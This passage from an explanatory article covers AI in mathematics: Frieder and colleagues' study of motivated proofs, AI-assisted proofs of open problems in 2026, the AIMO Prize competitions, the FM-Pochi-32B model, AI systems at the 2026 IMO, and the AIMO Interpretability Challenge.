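**Motivated proof.** We treat *P* as an unknown and narrow it down. The sum has *n* + 1 terms, none larger than *n*, so it is at most *n*² + *n*. A polynomial that grows no faster than this has degree at most 2, so *P*(*n*) = *a* + *bn* + *cn*². The first three sums are 0, 1 and 3, which gives *a* = 0, *b* + *c* = 1 and 2*b* + 4*c* = 3. Hence *b* = *c* = ½, and *P*(*n*) = (*n*² + *n*)/2. Checking three values doesn't prove the formula for every *n*, so we finish with the same induction as before.

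Both proofs are correct, but the motivated one also teaches a method that a reader could use to find a formula for the sum of the first *n* squares. Frieder and colleagues conjectured that a model able to write such proofs would also solve new problems better, because it would depend less on recalling published proofs or on brute-force search, though they called this speculative.

They tried the idea on two models, OpenAI's o1-preview and Meta's Llama 3.2-90B, using five elementary theorems. The models often wrote what the paper calls pseudo-motivations. One example came from a proof of Cantor's theorem, which says that no function *f* from a set *X* to the collection of its subsets reaches every subset. The key step is to consider the elements *x* that do not belong to *f*(*x*). For this step, o1-preview wrote that whether *x* belongs to *f*(*x*) was an important question, without explaining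 how one might think of it. Both models did better on a theorem about Euler's totient function.

Judging proofs was easier than writing them, at least for o1-preview. It recognised all 24 motivated proofs it saw and rejected 28 of the 30 unmotivated ones. Llama recognised 22 of the 24 but rejected only 11 of the 30, perhaps because it mistook a long, chatty style for motivation. Frieder and colleagues then showed each model a motivated and an unmotivated proof together and asked which was which. They concluded that comparing two proofs is easier than judging one, but their results support this only for Llama, whose accuracy rose from 61% to 77%, while o1-preview's fell from 96% to 90%. Neither change is strong evidence, because the study used five theorems and repeated trials of the same proofs, and the researchers stress that it was preliminary.

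Frieder and colleagues later revised the paper and added two authors, Sam Looi and Cameron Freer. In the new abstract, the group criticises existing datasets and benchmarks for "misdirections" as well as shortcomings.

### The proofs of 2026

Less than two years after the first version, AI systems were solving famous open problems. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, followed on 8 September. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code and no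 explanatory paper, and two organisations that support Lean endorsed the proof the next day.

Fully automated systems were therefore much closer than "out of reach" suggests, though the paper did say "currently". Leslie Ann Goldberg (2026), who works in the same Oxford department as Frieder, reports in *Mathematics and AI* that since the summer a single prompt telling a model to solve a problem and check the result carefully had been enough to settle some difficult problems that Goldberg had tried without success. This is close to the paper's description of a system that needs only to be pointed at a result. The Riemann proof is a less clear case, since Alpöge guided the search before Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

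Like Frieder and colleagues, others misjudged the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that, a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

The proofs also made the 2023 argument that a model's errors compound as its output gets longer outdated. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in a large set of new results the company released in October 2026 took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Length does less harm when a system can revise its work and a proof checker can reject mistakes. The 2023 article did anticipate combining models with proof checkers.

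The idea that automation would grow out of general systems has proved more accurate. Claude is a general assistant that people also use for writing and programming, not a specialised prover. But Frieder and colleagues expected copilots that help people understand mathematics to come first, with automated discovery built on them. Instead, models became able to prove major theorems while mathematicians were still complaining that they learned little from the results.

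It is hard to tell whether this required new kinds of data, because the companies have published little about training. OpenAI released ten summaries of its model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used and statistics on how many problems it had attempted, but its announcement doesn't describe the training data. The code of the Riemann proof is public, but readers can't tell from a proof what Claude was trained on. Either company may have used records of mathematical work much like those the paper called for, written by people or generated by models.

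Goldberg thinks a key ingredient was that the models had taken in the entire corpus of past mathematics. If that was enough, it counts against Frieder and colleagues' view, since the published literature consists mainly of the finished proofs that they thought inadequate. But this is an outside expert's judgement, not a disclosure by the developers.

An alternative to recording how people work is to train models by trial and error on proofs that Lean can check. The start-up Harmonic does this and generates its own practice problems, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About to Change Math*. Sequoia is an investment firm, so its enthusiasm is weak evidence about how well this works. Frieder and colleagues had written that time would tell whether human-annotated proofs were necessary. The claim that copilots need the proposed datasets is still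 unproven, and for finding proofs it now looks less likely than it did in 2024.

### Proofs without understanding

A defender of the paper could reply that solving open problems is the wrong test of a copilot, since a proof can settle a question without helping anyone understand it. Many mathematicians made a similar point in 2026. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, whom Alpöge credits with suggesting the Jacobian problem, told Fortune (2026) that one can check the counterexample, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Goldberg thinks it "doesn't really teach us anything", and compares a Lean proof to walking directions that specify every footstep, which would get you to your destination without teaching you the way.

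At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, Fields medallist Terence Tao urged the field to ask what its goals and values are (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). According to Goldberg, Tao thinks mathematicians were wrong to use open problems as a "proxy" for human understanding. Collas similarly calls what machines now produce the residue of mathematical work rather than its product (*Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, 2026).

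This problem is older than AI. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, complains that the profession gives the best jobs to people who prove the hardest theorems and looks down on exposition. Frieder and colleagues had made a milder version of the complaint in 2024, blaming journal page limits, among other things, for proofs that hide how their authors found them. Thirty-two mathematicians at a Harvard meeting in October 2026 proposed changing the incentives. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends giving credit for turning an important AI proof into readable mathematics and giving less weight to being the first to prove a result.

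Others were more enthusiastic. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician known for work on formal proof, called the Jacobian result "very exciting" in the same Fortune article. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Trefor Bazett thinks AI and human ingenuity could bring a golden age, and points to a Ramsey theory problem that a Carnegie Mellon University team solved in April 2026. The team combined code written by language models with automatic solvers and formal checking, which is close to how Frieder and colleagues imagined copilots using tools. The Carnegie Mellon paper links its result to a golden age that Gowers predicted in 2000. Ben Green of Oxford also sees the potential for a golden age, but warned at a Royal Society meeting that "much of what we value is under threat", according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*.

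The reply justifies the paper's goal. If mathematicians want understanding, they need ways to measure whether AI provides it, and counting solved problems doesn't do that. But the reply doesn't justify the forecast that automation would have to come after copilots. Nor does it show that explanation needs special data, because models that can find a difficult proof might also learn to explain it well without such data. A more direct test would be to repeat the small experiment on motivated proofs with the models of 2026, using theorems whose proofs they could not have memorised.

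In later statements, Frieder continued to emphasize what benchmarks leave out. In a May 2025 talk, *A Roadmap for Math Copilots*, Frieder described copilots as the "envisioned successors" to current language models and invited the audience to help with a new benchmark called BeyondProof. On 6 July 2026, Frieder and Philip Vonderlind taught a tutorial at ICML, *Evaluating and Training LLMs for Math Copilots and Theorem Proving*. The talk and tutorial came before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann announcements, so they don't show whether those results changed Frieder's mind.

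## Open competitions, models and tools for AI mathematics

Frieder and colleagues wanted benchmarks with unpublished problems and grading that covers more than the final answer. The AIMO Prize, which Frieder manages, provides unpublished problems, but its progress prizes still score only final answers.

### The AIMO Prize

The London trading firm XTX Markets created the $10 million AIMO Prize fund in 2023. Half of the money is for a grand prize. According to AIMO Prize's *About the Prize*, it will go to the first AI model to perform at IMO gold-medal level in an AIMO-approved competition. The model must read the problems in the same format as human contestants and write solutions that an expert panel can grade. Toulon reports in *Finance's biggest UK taxpayer has a $10m math problem* that the other $5 million is for "progress prizes".

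The progress prizes run on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests. Teams submit programs that have to answer 50 problems the teams have never seen. The first round had two hidden sets of problems. During the contest, a public leaderboard showed teams their scores on one set, so they could tune their programs to it, but a private leaderboard for the other set decided the ranking. The top five teams shared $253,952. The rest of the roughly $1.05 million pot would go to the first team to score at least 47 out of 50 on both sets, and would roll over if nobody did. According to the AIMO Prize, a team had to publish its code, method, data and model parameters to collect a prize, so that other teams could build on its work in the next round.

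| Round | Winner | Score out of 50 | First prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2024) | Numina | 29 | $131,072 |
| 2 (2025) | NemoSkills | 34 | $262,144 |
| 3 (2025–26) | Unconfirmed | 46 (provisional top score) | About $262,000 |

The scores are from *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026), a paper by a round 3 entrant. They understate the progress because the problems became harder each time.

Numina, a French non-profit, won the first AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Progress Prize against 1,160 other teams, according to PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024). It credited its success largely to a dataset of more than 800,000 competition problems with solutions, which it released. A Carnegie Mellon team came second, according to Wu, Sun and colleagues' *CMU-MATH team's innovative approach secures 2nd place at the AIMO prize* (2024). NemoSkills,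 a team that included NVIDIA researchers, won the second round with a model trained on 540,000 problems. The team gave its winnings to charity through NVIDIA's foundation, according to the company's *Math Test?*.

The third round attracted more than 4,000 teams, according to Frieder's event page on Luma. Each program had five hours on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU. A forum post by Deleted User 968128 (2025), in *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*, gives the bonus for reaching 47 as $1,589,248. The leading score in April 2026 was 46, but this was a leaderboard score from around the end of the contest and doesn't show who won or whether anyone earned the bonus.

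It is unclear exactly when Frieder became manager. Nitarach's references list the first contest under XTX's name, but list Frieder first in the entries for the second, dated 2024, and the third. This suggests Frieder had a leading role by the end of 2024. Besides organising the contests, Frieder presents their results to researchers and arranges access to AIMO's models and data.

### How far open models have caught up

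At ICML, Frieder (2025) reported in *AIMO Remarks* that open models were quickly catching up with proprietary ones where researchers agreed on which tasks to use as benchmarks, but that both kinds of model had similar limitations where there was no such agreement.

A test of OpenAI's o3-preview on the second round's problems is relevant to the first finding. According to Nitarach, the March 2025 test showed that commercial models could solve all 50 problems with enough computing power, while the best open entry on Kaggle solved 34. AIMO published an article about the test that September and announced in its title that the gap was shrinking. These scores alone show a gap of 16 problems, but not whether it was shrinking. Part of the gap may be due to computing power, since Kaggle entries had to run within the contest's limits.

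The third round is better evidence for Frieder's first finding. Nitarach entered gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, without any further training, and it averaged 39.3 out of 50 over 21 runs. A year earlier, a team had needed special training to score 34 on easier problems. But open models caught up partly because OpenAI, a company known for its closed models, released gpt-oss-120b.

Nitarach's experiments also give an idea of what the contest measures. The program asked the model for eight answers to each problem and took a weighted majority vote. Voting helps less when the attempts share the same mistakes. If *N* attempts have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth only

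*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent attempts. Eight attempts with ρ = 0.3 are worth about 2.6. Nitarach therefore gave the attempts different instructions, such as to start with small cases or to work backwards, in the hope that they would go wrong in different ways. None of these changes reliably improved the score. Switching to a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, lowered the average by about eight points, so the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions.

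Nitarach argues that the instructions didn't help because the errors were already uncorrelated, and cites the estimates of ρ for individual problems, which were all negative. But the negative values are an artefact of the paper's formula, which always gives −1/(*N* − 1) when some of the *N* attempts succeed and others fail, whatever the true correlation is. That is −0.5 for three attempts and about −0.14 for eight. The finding that the instructions didn't help still stands, but the reason is unknown.

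Luck also affected the scores. Identical runs of Nitarach's program scored from 34 to 42, so a difference of a point or two on the leaderboard is weak evidence that one program is better than another.

Frieder's second finding is harder to check, because without an agreed benchmark there is no common score to compare.

### The Fields Model Initiative and FM-Pochi-32B

In June 2026, AIMO launched a contest in which experts grade proofs of six IMO-style problems. Entrants must build on one of three fully open model families (OLMo, SmolLM or Apertus), according to the AIMO Prize (2026).

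Frieder's Fields Model Initiative offers researchers computing power and access to the best systems from AIMO's contests, and aims to turn the contests' "tremendous engineering effort" into scientific knowledge, according to its *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*. The Initiative also hosts FM-Pochi-32B, a proof-writing model with 32 billion parameters. The model's Hugging Face page acknowledges resources from the Initiative and NII's language model centre but does not name Frieder, and his founding of the Initiative is not evidence that he built the model.

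FM-Pochi-32B is based on OLMo 3.1 32B Think, a model from the research institute AllenAI. This base fits the new contest's rules, though it is unclear whether the developers entered FM-Pochi-32B. They trained it to imitate a larger "teacher" model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. First they replaced OLMo's tokenizer, which splits text into short pieces called tokens, with DeepSeek's, so that both models choose from the same list of tokens. FM-Pochi-32B could then learn to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, which is more informative than only the token the teacher picks. For example, if the teacher gives "hence" 60% and "so" 35%, FM-Pochi-32B learns that both are reasonable. In the last stage of training, it generated its own text and learned from the teacher's probabilities at each step.

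The developers also added an "attention sink". In ordinary self-attention, the weights on the tokens add up to 1, so every token has to take information from somewhere. A sink adds a learned term, exp(*b*), to the denominator, so the total can fall below 1. With *b* = 2, the weights of 67%, 24% and 9% in the earlier example would fall to about 40%, 15% and 5%.

The finished model works in rounds. At the "high" setting, it writes 64 proofs per round, checks each one 32 times and ranks them. It then revises some of the best proofs using the criticism from the checks, for up to eight rounds. The same model writes and checks the proofs, so it may miss an error both when writing a proof and when checking it.

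FM-Pochi-32B scored 21 out of 42 on the 2026 IMO problems, equivalent to a bronze medal. It got full marks on problems 1, 4 and 5 and no marks on the rest. Former IMO competitors graded its answers without an official marking scheme, so the score is unofficial.

The model did better on the 2025 problems, with 30 points, but another AI model, GPT-5.6-sol, graded those answers. The 2025 problems had also been public for about a year, so the model's training data may have included them. On problem 3, FM-Pochi-32B found the correct value, 4, and gave a valid construction, but a false step invalidated the other half of the proof. It got 2 points out of 7, while a contest that checked only the final answer would have given it full credit.

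### Human and AI graders at the 2026 IMO

NVIDIA's open-weight system took part officially in the 2026 IMO. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* that the official human graders gave its proofs 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff. AI graders gave them about 32. The whole difference came from problems 3 and 6, for which the official graders gave one point each.

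Two extra points could have turned a silver-medal score of 27 into an apparent gold. Adding AI graders might not prevent such errors, because the system's internal checker and a separate jury of models both gave too much credit on the same two problems. This led Moshkov and colleagues to suspect a shared blind spot. FM-Pochi-32B's score of 30 for 2025 could contain a similar error of unknown size.

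The system combines three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters. It starts with 384 attempts at each problem, then checks and revises them over several rounds, as FM-Pochi-32B does. The full run took about 4,800 GPU-hours, or 800 per problem. A program in AIMO's third round had five GPU-hours for 50 problems, or six minutes per problem. The GPUs were different and proofs take more work than final answers, but the gap is so large that most people who can download the model could not repeat the result.

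This is very close to what XTX set out to encourage, a publicly shared model that can win IMO gold. Moshkov and colleagues released the two versions they had trained for proofs, along with the training data and code. Nitarach cites a 2025 paper by Moshkov and colleagues for the method that won the second round of AIMO's earlier contests. But the grand prize requires a gold-level performance in an AIMO-approved competition, and it is unclear whether the IMO itself would count or whether AIMO has awarded the prize.

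Huawei and Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote, did better than NVIDIA, with perfect scores. The news site 中华网, in *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, congratulating Huawei on 42 points. A day later, Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported the same score for Xiaohongshu's model. NVIDIA's system had no outside tools. Huawei's was designed for the contest and could use software for algebra and geometric drawing, according to 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*.

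All four systems worked on the same new problems, so the scores show that AI could solve the whole 2026 paper and that FM-Pochi-32B was far from doing so. They don't show which of the two systems with perfect scores is better, or how much of Huawei's lead over the open models came from a better model rather than from tools, computing power or special preparation.

Newclid is an open-source tool for solving geometry problems. Frieder's Hugging Face profile lists two organisations with Newclid in their names, but it doesn't show what Frieder contributed.

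### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

Entrants in the AIMO Interpretability Challenge are asked to distinguish robust from spurious reasoning, mainly by examining what happens inside the model. Even a perfect score doesn't show whether a model used a method that works on similar problems or relied on an accidental feature of the question.

Under the rules in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), entrants get one problem, one model that solves it and one kind of change to the problem. They have to predict whether the model will still succeed after the change. The Fields Model Initiative's page is less clear about the format. It says that each problem comes with one of two models, but also that entrants identify the robust model "from each pair".

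The organisers find the correct label with a counterfactual test, in which they change the problem and run the model again. They produce many versions of each problem by turning it into a template with a short program that calculates the answer.

One template has a triangle ABC in which the bisector of angle B meets AC at X. A second point Y lies on the circle through A, B and X, with CY = CX, and the line XY meets BC at E. The task is to write the length BE as a fraction *m*/*n* in lowest terms and give *m* + *n*. With BC = 8, CA = 9 and AB = 2, for example, BE is 608/805 and the answer is 1,413. Other side lengths generally give other answers, so a model that had only memorised the original answer would fail.

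Other changes include renaming the variables, adding irrelevant information, introducing typing errors and removing a condition so that the problem has no solution. In early trials, rephrasing one problem cut GPT-5.2's success rate from 100% to 60%. Qwen3.5's rate on another fell from 100% to 10% when experts made the problem unsolvable. The organisers picked these cases to show that the changes can mislead strong models, so they are weak evidence of the average effect.

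Under the formal rule, a model counts as non-robust on a problem only if it fails on most of the changed versions. GPT-5.2 would therefore still count as robust at 60%, unless the organisers discarded the case. They plan to leave out cases where the effect is unclear, which makes the labels more reliable but the task easier than judging a model in real use. A robust label also applies only to the kinds of change tested.

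The main track uses top models of any size from AIMO's third round. The other track allows only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, to accommodate methods that would be too expensive to train on larger ones. The plan was to test entries on 30 private problems with at least eight models, giving about 240 cases.

Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple methods on a sample, using a small model. One predicted robustness from the model's internal activity as it finished reading the problem, and was right up to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The other used signs of the model's confidence as it worked, and reached 69%. The rules also allow methods that use only a model's outputs, so an entry could win without explaining how the model reasons.

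Frieder is on the advisory board, not among the core organisers, and helps with infrastructure design and access to AIMO's models and data. According to the organisers' biography, Frieder founded Benchmarks & Baselines, a non-profit that tests language models on reasoning, and has degrees in mathematics and computer science. The biography states that Frieder "studied toward a PhD" at Oxford, but not whether Frieder completed it.

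The organisers planned to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December 2026 and to hold a workshop on the results later that month.
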